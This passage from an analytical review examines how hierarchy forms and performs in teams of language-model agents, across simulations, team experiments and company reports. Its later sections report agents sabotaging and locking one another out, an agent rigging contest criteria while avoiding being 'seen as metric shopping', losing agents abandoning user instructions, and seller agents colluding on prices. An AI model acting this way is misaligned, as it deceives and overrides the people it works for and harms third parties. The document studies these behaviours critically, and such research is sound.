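This rule alone can produce a coefficient as large as those reported. Suppose six of the 18 agents make no proposals, four make one, four make two and four make three. Suppose the 12 proposers are also equally persuasive, each with an authority score of 0.4. The correlation between proposals and authority is then 0.82, although making more proposals does not raise a proposer's score. The real agents may have behaved differently, but the coefficient cannot show whether they did. A better test would leave out the agents that made no proposals.

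A match between a proposal and a decision also doesn't show that the proposal influenced the decision. If agent B has spent most of its time growing grain for 20 rounds and agent A proposes that it continue, A gets credit for a decision B would probably have made anyway. Since the agents quickly formed steady habits, such matches should be easy to achieve. To show control, the researchers would have to compare what B planned before the proposal with what it did afterwards.

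The published results also give little reason to think that the same agents stayed in charge. Authority remained unequally distributed throughout the 30 rounds, which Ji and colleagues describe as lasting stratification. But the distribution can stay unequal while different agents hold the most authority at different times. In their regressions, an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority in either version, with or without controlling for its number of proposals.

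The group of agents with high authority stood out more when skills were complementary, which fits the idea that dividing tasks makes control less equal. The link between proposals and authority was about equally strong whether or not skills were complementary. After controlling for proposals, Ji and colleagues found that agents who adjusted their own work to fit the community's needs had slightly higher authority, but only in the version with complementary skills. They suggest that helpful adjustments are easier to notice when everyone has a distinct role.

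Ji and colleagues divided the agents before the simulation began, placing 12 in two families of six and leaving the other six without relatives. The program also set how closely agents identified with one another at the start and included a rule protecting kinship ties. When agents had symmetric skills, 34.2% of proposals were made within a family, but only 6.9% were made between the two families. The starting conditions probably explain some of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that agents without assigned families would form such circles.

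With symmetric skills, the two families were the same size and had the same abilities, but members of the first ended with an average total benefit of 51.0, compared with 42.4 for the second. This difference may be due to chance, because the program drew each agent's preferences at random.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary language-model agents. Without the modules for emotion, ethics and identity, the share of proposals that DeepSeek-V3 agents addressed to others fell from 44% to 14%, and their average authority score fell from 0.186 to 0.056. The fall in authority may largely reflect the fall in proposals, because most agents now planned only for themselves, and agents that propose nothing to others score 0. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, authority scores fell by 39% while the share of proposals to others hardly changed, so the modules may also affect how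 often agents accept proposals. Ji and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, but they report the same figures for it as for DeepSeek-V3 on several measures, to three decimal places, so it adds little independent support.

### The first name in the directory

A trivial difference may be enough to make one language-model agent the leader. In an experiment called Civ50, Y Combinator Labs (the research arm of an American start-up investor) and the company Olam Labs put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into the computer game Minecraft for three hours. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, the researchers told the agents to build a thriving civilisation but assigned no posts and set up no government. The agents could gather materials, build, run programs, message one another, and use a shared directory and shared documents.

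Ada was the first name in the directory, and 46 of the 49 other agents sent their first direct message to her. The agents had not held an election or discussed who should lead. Ada received 616 messages in all, wrote a plan for the settlement and began making decisions about building, storage and tasks. Other agents asked her permission before acting.

Ada's position gave her control over the whole group. After the third night, when monsters had already killed many agents, she told the others to stop distant exploration and digging and to wait in lit, closed shelters for safe tasks. This protected them but left the colony with less food and fewer materials. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out that death did the agents little harm, because they returned to life immediately and lost only their equipment.

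The directory order is a plausible cause of Ada's lead. Identical agents tend to make the same choice, and here nearly all of them chose the same contact. Once 46 agents had written to Ada, Ada had more information about the colony than any other agent, which gave them a good reason to write again. But this was one run with one model, so it cannot separate the effect of the directory order from the effects of Ada's name or early decisions. Repeating the experiment with the directory in a different order for each agent would test this explanation.

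The same researchers found signs that the model and the task matter too. They set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents in other games. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, they concluded that the GPT agents behaved more like a hive, whereas the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. GPT-6.1 Sol agents had gathered around one leader in Civ50, but apparently did not do so in these contests.

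### What happens when a designer imposes inequality

Other simulations start with a hierarchy and measure its effect on the group. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a language model a shared fund of $120 and asked each copy how much to withdraw in each round, for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 remained, the fund collapsed and the game ended.

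In every round, an agent earns a third of what it withdraws plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the fund. Withdrawing $3 therefore earns it $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, so it gains $0.25 at the expense of the other three. If each of the four agents withdraws $15, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and they can repeat this until the end.

Borah's framework, SovSim, has four versions of this game. It adapts a single-round experiment in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker gave human players similar roles.

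- **Equal agents:** all four decide at the same time, and each can withdraw up to $30.
- **Boss:** three workers decide first. The boss sees their choices and then decides, with the same $30 limit.
- **King:** three peasants decide first. The king sees their choices and can then take everything that is left.
- **Misreporting king:** the king also announces the size of the fund before the peasants decide, and may lie about it. The peasants see only the announcement.

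Borah tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, with five runs of each version. The survival rate, meaning the share of runs in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds, was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. The table shows the survival rates for six of the models.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
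|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell has five runs, so a single run accounts for 20 percentage points and small differences in the table mean little. The overall decline is too large and consistent to dismiss, but it may not hold for the stronger models available in late 2026.

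Turn order can matter even when no agent has a higher formal limit. GPT-4o-mini's fund survived every run among equals but no run with a boss, even though the boss had the same limit as the workers.

A king who empties the fund early usually harms himself as well. Suppose the three peasants withdraw $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes everything, he earns $25 and the game ends. If he takes only $15, he earns $20, the fund recovers, and he can earn $240 over 12 rounds. Taking everything therefore makes sense only at the end. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, kings running on GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

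Other models destroyed the fund almost immediately. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what the peasants left, and the fund never lasted beyond the first round. In a separate test, the same model chose a sustainable withdrawal in all 50 questions, so poor arithmetic does not explain this result. Across the 11 models, the fund tended to run out sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of the remainder (correlation −0.86). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a king who takes everything ends the game in that round.

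The role itself seems to affect a model's reasoning. People classified samples of the agents' written reasoning as cooperative or self-interested. GPT-4o's reasoning was cooperative in 90% of cases when it played an ordinary king, but in only 50% when the king could misreport.

SovSim shows how unequal power affects a group, but not how one agent gets that power. Borah chooses the king before the first round. Equal agents cannot create a king because they act at the same time, cannot talk, and cannot give one another rights. A study of how such a hierarchy forms could let equal agents vote on who moves last, or let them sell the right to do so.

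### Which causes the simulations vary

A simulation can show that a ranking appeared without showing why. To test whether a factor such as task division or outside options caused the ranking, researchers have to change that factor while keeping the rest of the simulation the same.

| Simulation | What the researchers varied | What they can say about hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Rachum and colleagues | How reliably agents recognised one another, and how many members were new | A ranking formed, depended on recognition, and partly survived the replacement of most members |
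| Chen and colleagues | The route and the networks' starting values | One agent led throughout or leadership alternated, but starting positions also differed |
| Ji and colleagues | Whether skills were symmetric or complementary | Authority was unequal in both versions, but the same agents may not have kept it |
| Civ50 | Nothing, in the single run with 50 agents | One agent became the centre of the group |
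| Borah | Turn order, withdrawal rights and control of information | Imposed inequality reduced cooperation |

Only Ji and colleagues vary anything close to task division, by changing what agents are good at. Their agents can still choose their work in every round, so the experiment does not test a fixed assignment of tasks. Chen and colleagues change which manoeuvres the job requires but do not assign them to particular agents.

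None of the five varies outside options. The game used by Rachum and colleagues would be a simple way to start testing them, because a clash between two hawks is a form of disagreement. Suppose one of the six agents lost only 4 in a clash instead of 10. Playing hawk would then be worthwhile for that agent if its opponent played hawk less than 71% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. According to bargaining theory, it would usually rank near the top. If it came top no more often than the others, that would be evidence against the idea that unequal disagreement payoffs produce hierarchy among learning agents.

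## Experiments that compare flat and hierarchical teams

Hierarchy may also spread because it improves teams' results. Developers will usually keep a coordinator if the team does better with one, and agents that can choose how to organise themselves have the same reason to appoint one. This explanation matters most for agents that share one reward, since they have nothing to bargain over but can still gain by putting one agent in charge. If flat teams do just as well with fewer resources, a lasting hierarchy among such agents must have some other cause.

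### A manager that can order revisions

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares a hierarchical and a flat team designed to differ only in one agent's authority. In both, five agents write a business report about a laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher collects the data, an Analyst looks for patterns, a Writer drafts the report, a Critic checks its claims, and a Manager passes the work along. The Manager can reject an agent's output and order a revision up to twice per report in the hierarchical team, but can only comment in the flat one.

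Each version wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, 86 runs in total. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both versions. Five language models then scored every report.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
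| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (*d* = 0.42) and on clarity of writing (*d* = 0.34), which includes conciseness. *d* is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The quality gap was small in absolute terms, less than a tenth of a point for utility. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

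Agachan and colleagues think the cause is sycophancy, a tendency to comply with an authority's criticism even when it isn't useful. In their explanation, a Writer told to revise keeps its analysis but softens its claims. The drafts fit this explanation. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, but in the 31 runs where the Writer revised its draft, the second version had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000. The median revision kept 88% of the earlier text. The Manager could not punish an agent that ignored it, so the Writer's compliance came from how the model responds to instructions. However, counting hedging words doesn't distinguish evasion from justified caution.

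Each additional revision was associated with a clarity score 0.14 points lower. This is only a correlation, because the Manager chose what to send back, and a weak first draft could cause both more revisions and a low final score. The estimate also depends heavily on three runs in which the Manager asked for a third revision and the software blocked it. Without those runs, the difference shrinks to 0.07 points.

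The flat version still has a Manager because the team needs a way to pass work from one agent to the next, and because removing the Manager would have changed the number of roles as well as the authority. This Manager has little discretion because it must follow the order Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic. But it reads only the latest output, while the hierarchical Manager reads everything the team has produced, so the two versions also differ in how much information the Manager has.

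A larger difference is that the flat run ends after the Critic's review, so no agent acts on the Critic's comments. The experiment therefore compares first drafts with drafts that agents often revised under orders. It can't show whether a revision that a peer suggested would have done less harm.

It is also unclear whether people would notice the difference. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that were not ties, a split that could easily be due to chance.

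### Fixed order, a coordinator or full autonomy

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 25,000 tasks with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows her four main protocols. The teams of eight used GPT-4.1 mini, and the teams of 16 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a different mix of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Protocol | How agents divide the work | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents |
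|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce their intended roles at once, then all make a final choice | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

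A separate language model gave each solution four marks from 1 to 4, and the quality score is their total divided by 16. A score of 0.875 is therefore 14 points out of 16, and 0.767 is about 12.3. Dochkina wrote artificial tasks and used no human judges. She notes that model judges may prefer longer answers.

Despite the paper's title, the coordinator outperformed both protocols in which agents chose simultaneously. In these results, a fixed order worked best, followed by a coordinator and then full autonomy.

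A fixed order makes the agents unequal, because later agents have to work around the first one's choices. If the order stays the same across tasks, the first agent always has this control over the agenda and the last always has the most information. Dochkina didn't measure whose choices shaped the final result, so the best protocol may contain a hierarchy of influence even though it has no coordinator.

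The Sequential protocol also lets agents see one another's finished work, which the coordinator's workers cannot do because they all work at the same time. The comparison would be fairer if the coordinator assigned roles to agents working one after another.

Dochkina reports that shallow hierarchies formed without instructions. She measured their depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another. Depth rose from 1 to 2 as teams grew from 4 to 64 agents, and averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest. The hierarchies were based on dependence rather than command, and there is little sign that they lasted. Agents kept inventing new roles, and teams of eight used 5,006 different role names, though some names may have described much the same job.

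Weaker models may benefit from fixed roles without benefiting from a coordinator. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when agents chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only models above some level of ability. When the comparison was with a coordinator instead of fixed roles, however, GLM-5 did better in the Sequential protocol (0.800 against 0.713), and so did GPT-4.1 mini, the small model in the teams of eight.

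### Elected leaders

Agents can also choose their own leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 agents manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to six cycles. Each cycle, every agent privately decided how much to harvest. The remainder then grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum, and the game ended if the resource ran out.

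In the election version, four agents with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive are candidates. Each proposes a policy for the cycle, the other agents vote, and the winner's policy goes to the whole group. Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. They harvested 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer than groups with one fixed leader.

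The averages do not show the large differences between leaders. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest. An equality score of 1, the maximum, means that every agent harvested the same amount.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, average of four personalities | 167 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
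| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A fixed leader with a prosocial personality, which favours the group's total reward, did better than elected leaders on every measure. But elections protect the group from a bad leader, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

Even the elected leader in the fishery has no authority in the strict sense, because agents harvest privately and nothing forces them to follow the policy. The leader can persuade the others but has no right to a larger share. This may help explain the contrast with Borah's SovSim, where giving one agent the right to empty a shared fund usually destroyed the fund. Winning elections also gave a candidate no obvious control over discussion. In groups with one candidate of each personality, agents mentioned the competitive candidates or invited them to speak about as often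 as the prosocial ones.

Leadership may not account for the whole gain. Only the leader sees how much each agent actually harvested, and it reports on this to the group. The candidates' personalities also affect their own harvests, whether or not they win. Groups without a leader consist entirely of agents with neutral personalities. Testing a leaderless group with the same mix of personalities and an accurate harvest report would separate these effects from the effect of leadership.

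Self-government may also help only when there is enough to share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a similar fishery game with five agents. Self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared when the fishery could no longer feed all five agents.

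### Results that favour hierarchy

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team organised like a company with a flat one. In the company version, a top layer with a chief executive and two other officers plans the work and decides how many agents to use. A middle layer drafts and reviews the answer, and a final layer puts it into the required form. In the flat version, agents with the same job titles discuss the question as peers for up to three rounds.

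The table gives the flat team's score first and the hierarchical team's second, both out of 100.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several passages) | 50.3 / 69.0 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 14.6 / 32.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 62.5 / 64.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading questions, some with no answer) | 28.8 / 63.4 | 31.1 / 63.1 | 28.2 / 44.8 |

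The hierarchical team won seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. The savings are unsurprising because the top layer can leave agents out, while the flat version always includes all of them. Still, they show that a hierarchical team doesn't always use more tokens than a flat one, although it did in the experiment with the Manager.

Hierarchical teams gained the most over flat teams on SQuAD 2.0, partly because they more often declined to answer questions that had no answer. They declined in 19% to 37% of such cases, while flat teams almost never did. For GPT-5 mini, the rate was 3.0% in flat teams and 22.6% in hierarchical ones. Even if every question had been unanswerable, that increase would explain less than 20 points of the 35-point gain.

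Answer format may explain some of the flat team's remaining deficit. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. If the reference answer has two words and the team's ten-word reply includes both, the reply scores 33 out of 100. The hierarchical version ends with an agent that only puts the answer in the required form, while in the flat version the agent that writes the answer also takes part in the discussion. Adding a separate formatting step to the flat team would test how much of its deficit comes from format.

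*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing 20 related programming tasks within teams of up to five identical agents. The researchers either assigned the tasks in advance or let the agents claim tasks themselves and settle the division by exchanging messages.

The possible gain from a team depends on how much of the work can happen at the same time. If that share is *p*, Amdahl's law limits the speed of *n* agents, relative to one, to

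1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. The teams' median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent when the researchers assigned tasks, and 0.88 times when agents chose their own tasks. The self-organised teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4, partly because agents overwrote one another's files or started tasks before the work they depended on was ready.

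Self-organised teams coped better with slow members, because faster agents could take over unfinished tasks. The average agent waited a median of 1.42 seconds for the slowest, compared with 2.64 seconds under fixed assignments.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned tasks centralised, but no agent in those teams commanded another. The experiment shows the benefit of a settled division of tasks, which a team's designer could also provide in a written list.

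### Why the results disagree

Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when the manager can check the work and hurts when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment doesn't test the first half of this claim, because the list of specifications was the only part of the report they could check against a fixed answer, and 85 of the 86 reports restated every specification correctly. The Manager therefore had almost nothing to fix.

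In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) tested four small language models on questions with known answers. Flat teams debated and then voted, while in hierarchical teams a leader gave instructions and made the final decision. Flat teams scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons. They led by an average of 5.3 points according to the researchers' statistical test, though the accuracies listed in the paper imply 8.2. The lead was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning.

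However, even when a question has a known answer, the manager may have no way to check the team's answer. A leader can only think again about a commonsense question, whereas the manager of a programming team can run tests. The claim about checking could therefore still be true for managers with such tools.

The largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the task matters too. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same computing budget for each structure. The table shows average success rates on five of its six benchmarks. Peers exchange messages directly and try to reach consensus.

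| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

All these tasks have answers that researchers can check, but neither kind of team does better on every one. Using a coordinator instead of peers changes the success rate by at most five percentage points here, while using a team instead of one agent changes it by up to 29. Both kinds of team do well at financial analysis because agents can study its parts separately, but they do badly at planning in Minecraft, where the steps depend on one another.

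Coordinators seemed to catch more mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that, relative to a single agent, errors grew 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator and 7.8-fold in teams of peers. But teams with a coordinator did not perform better overall, with an average success rate of 46.3% compared with 47.7% for teams of peers.

Kim and colleagues used measurable features, such as the number of tools and a single agent's success rate, to predict which of five structures, including one agent alone, would perform best. They were right for 87% of the combinations they had held back. Predicting success rates on a new type of task was much harder, so a designer with an unfamiliar task would still need to test both flat and hierarchical teams.

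Model strength explains the results less well. The small models tested by Muralidharan and colleagues did worse in hierarchies, though they should have done better if weak models needed a leader. Llama models with about 8 billion parameters did better in flat teams on all four of that study's tests, but better in hierarchical teams on two of the three tests used by Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 mini did better in hierarchical teams on all three.

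The coordinator does not necessarily need to be the strongest model. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, Anthropic models succeeded 42% of the time when a weaker model coordinated stronger ones, compared with 32% when all of them were strong. OpenAI's and Google's models did better when all were strong, but for all three companies, having strong workers mattered more than having a strong coordinator.

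Part of the disagreement probably arises because researchers change other things when they add a hierarchy. The experiments by Muralidharan and colleagues, for example, replace a vote with one agent's decision. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, a gain of eight points from voting alone. The real gain should be smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the leader also sees the others' answers before it decides. Testing a flat team in which one randomly chosen member makes the final decision would show how much the vote contributes.

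### What developers report from practice

Companies that build agent systems have mostly chosen some hierarchy, but their accounts don't isolate the effect of hierarchy. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent directs several subagents that search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's internal tests.

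This experiment compares a team with a single agent, so it doesn't test whether a hierarchy outperforms a flat team. Much of the gain may also come from extra computation. In Anthropic's analysis of a web-search benchmark, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. A flat team using as many tokens might also have outperformed the single agent.

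The lead agent also caused agency loss when its instructions were vague. After it told subagents to research "the semiconductor shortage", one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead could not correct them while they worked, because it had to wait for every subagent to finish. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic improved the results by telling the lead to give each subagent a clear goal, limits and output format.

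At the time, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because its parts depend too much on one another. Cursor's later experience suggests that a suitable division of work can overcome some of this difficulty. After its equal coding agents got stuck waiting for a lock on a shared file, the company removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more reliable, but according to Lin, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

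Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners studied the program and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers completed the tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this design, hundreds of workers could change the same program with few conflicts. In one trial, the system ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

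Lin's account is good evidence that the new system worked better on large projects, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the planners' authority, because the new system also gave agents narrower jobs and a fresh start in each cycle. Lin also says that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the choice of model or the software around it.

Cursor also removed one controlling role, an integrator it had created to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes. This role was much like agent A's in the merging example. The integrator caused more delays than it prevented, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The final design therefore assigns tasks through a hierarchy but lets workers merge their own changes.

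## Equal agents on working computer systems

Cursor decided in advance which agents would plan and which would carry out the plans. To find out whether equal agents create such roles themselves, researchers have to watch them share real machines and files for hours without putting any of them in charge. Anthropic published several such experiments in August 2026. A month earlier, agents at OpenAI had organised themselves during a test in which they were supposed to work alone.

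### Three copies with conflicting instructions

In Anthropic's lockout experiment, three copies of one model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, so at most one could complete its task. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could control. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in agents doing real work. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each Claude model.

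With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ends the conflict by taking away the others' access |
| Passivity | All the agents but one refuse to go on |
| Truce | All three agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down |
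| Unsettled | None of these happens within the four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the results. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

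The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended, so it includes truces that followed a temporary lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent called revoking the others' access "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of endless conflict.

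The three agents had the same model, rights and stakes, so unequal outside options cannot explain which of them won by force. Timing probably mattered most, because an agent that has lost its access can't easily retaliate. The winner gained only narrow control. It could keep the others away from the program, like the owner of an asset in Hart and Moore's theory, but it did not assign them work. One conflict over one program also can't show whether the same agent would win the next.

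Many of the truces put no agent in charge. The agents apologised in notes to one another, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic suspects that reaching a truce depends partly on whether a model considers how others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

Conflicts like this can start without an obvious contradiction. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes in their instructions may set them against each other, even in systems meant to be cooperative.

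### Contests that the agents arranged themselves

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept the codebase. In one case, the agent working in Rust expected to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It wanted criteria that looked neutral enough for the others to accept but probably favoured Rust. Some recorded reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the codebase.

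The Rust agent was using agenda control. Suppose the Rust version runs fastest, the Go version is quickest to build, and the TypeScript version is easiest for the existing staff to maintain. Each criterion is defensible but leads to a different winner. The agent whose criterion the others accept has then largely decided the result, even though everyone agreed to the contest and nobody cheated.

Bargaining theory suggests why the others might accept a biased contest. If the conflict would otherwise continue until time runs out, each agent expects to get nothing, so even a 20% chance of winning is an improvement. An agent that recognised the bias would still do better to propose its own criterion. The losers accepted, which suggests that they didn't notice the bias, didn't expect to get better terms, or cared more about ending the conflict than about winning.

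The losing agents also abandoned instructions that they had no authority to set aside. A user had told each of them to convert the program to a particular language, and no user had approved the procedure under which they gave way. The winner's authority over the codebase therefore rested entirely on an agreement among the agents, and a user who learned of the contest would have no obvious reason to respect the result.

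### Building a game with and without a chief executive

Anthropic's game-building experiment gave agents compatible goals. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a discussion forum and a store for its code. Anthropic tested five models with three prompts:

- **No set roles:** the agents should form teams and work together.
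- **Set roles:** the prompt listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- **Chief executive:** the prompt named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference. All three prompts produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that human players could not follow. The agents' poor judgment about what makes a game enjoyable may have hidden any advantage of one form of organisation over another, since a CEO with poor taste can only direct the others towards a bad game.

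The model made a much bigger difference to how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured this partly by the share of proposed changes that reached the main copy of the program. This share fell as teams grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

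The other measure, code sharing, captures how far agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent has worked on, Anthropic takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files of which the agent wrote a larger part. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A simple average would give 0.5. The weighting prevents a few small edits to other agents' files from making an agent look collaborative.

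Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by working separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of sharing. Dividing the work into separate files should produce little hierarchy while the division lasts, because the others have no power over an agent that needs nothing from them. But the parts of a game eventually have to work together, and an agent whose files the others rely on could then gain influence.

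Anthropic averaged both measures over the three prompts, so the results don't show whether the appointed CEO changed who controlled the work. The other agents may have obeyed the CEO without building a better game, or they may have ignored it. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know how often agents carried out the CEO's assignments, and how often they carried out ordinary members' requests under the other two prompts.

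### What identical agents do without a leader

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This is a practical example of the symmetry problem from leader election. Talking to one another didn't always help. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers that can compile themselves, although they could have used their messages to divide up the possibilities. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

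Agents that behave alike can also use up a shared resource without any of them controlling it. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A rule for taking turns would have helped every agent. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, though whoever proposed an adopted rule would gain some control over the others.

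In a search for software flaws, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, 15 open-source projects and a shared forum, and asked them to review one another's findings. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Nobody assigned the searches, but a separate agent had the final say on which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group had an advantage in this comparison because it could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found lay outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

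This task suited a team without a leader, since an agent that missed a flaw did not hold up the others. Sellers in a pricing game also reached a common policy without a leader. The sellers were three to eight agents with the same costs and the same instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, one offered in the first round to coordinate which seller served which part of the market, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they needed no coordinator because they could see one another's prices on a public list, and they matched them to the penny.

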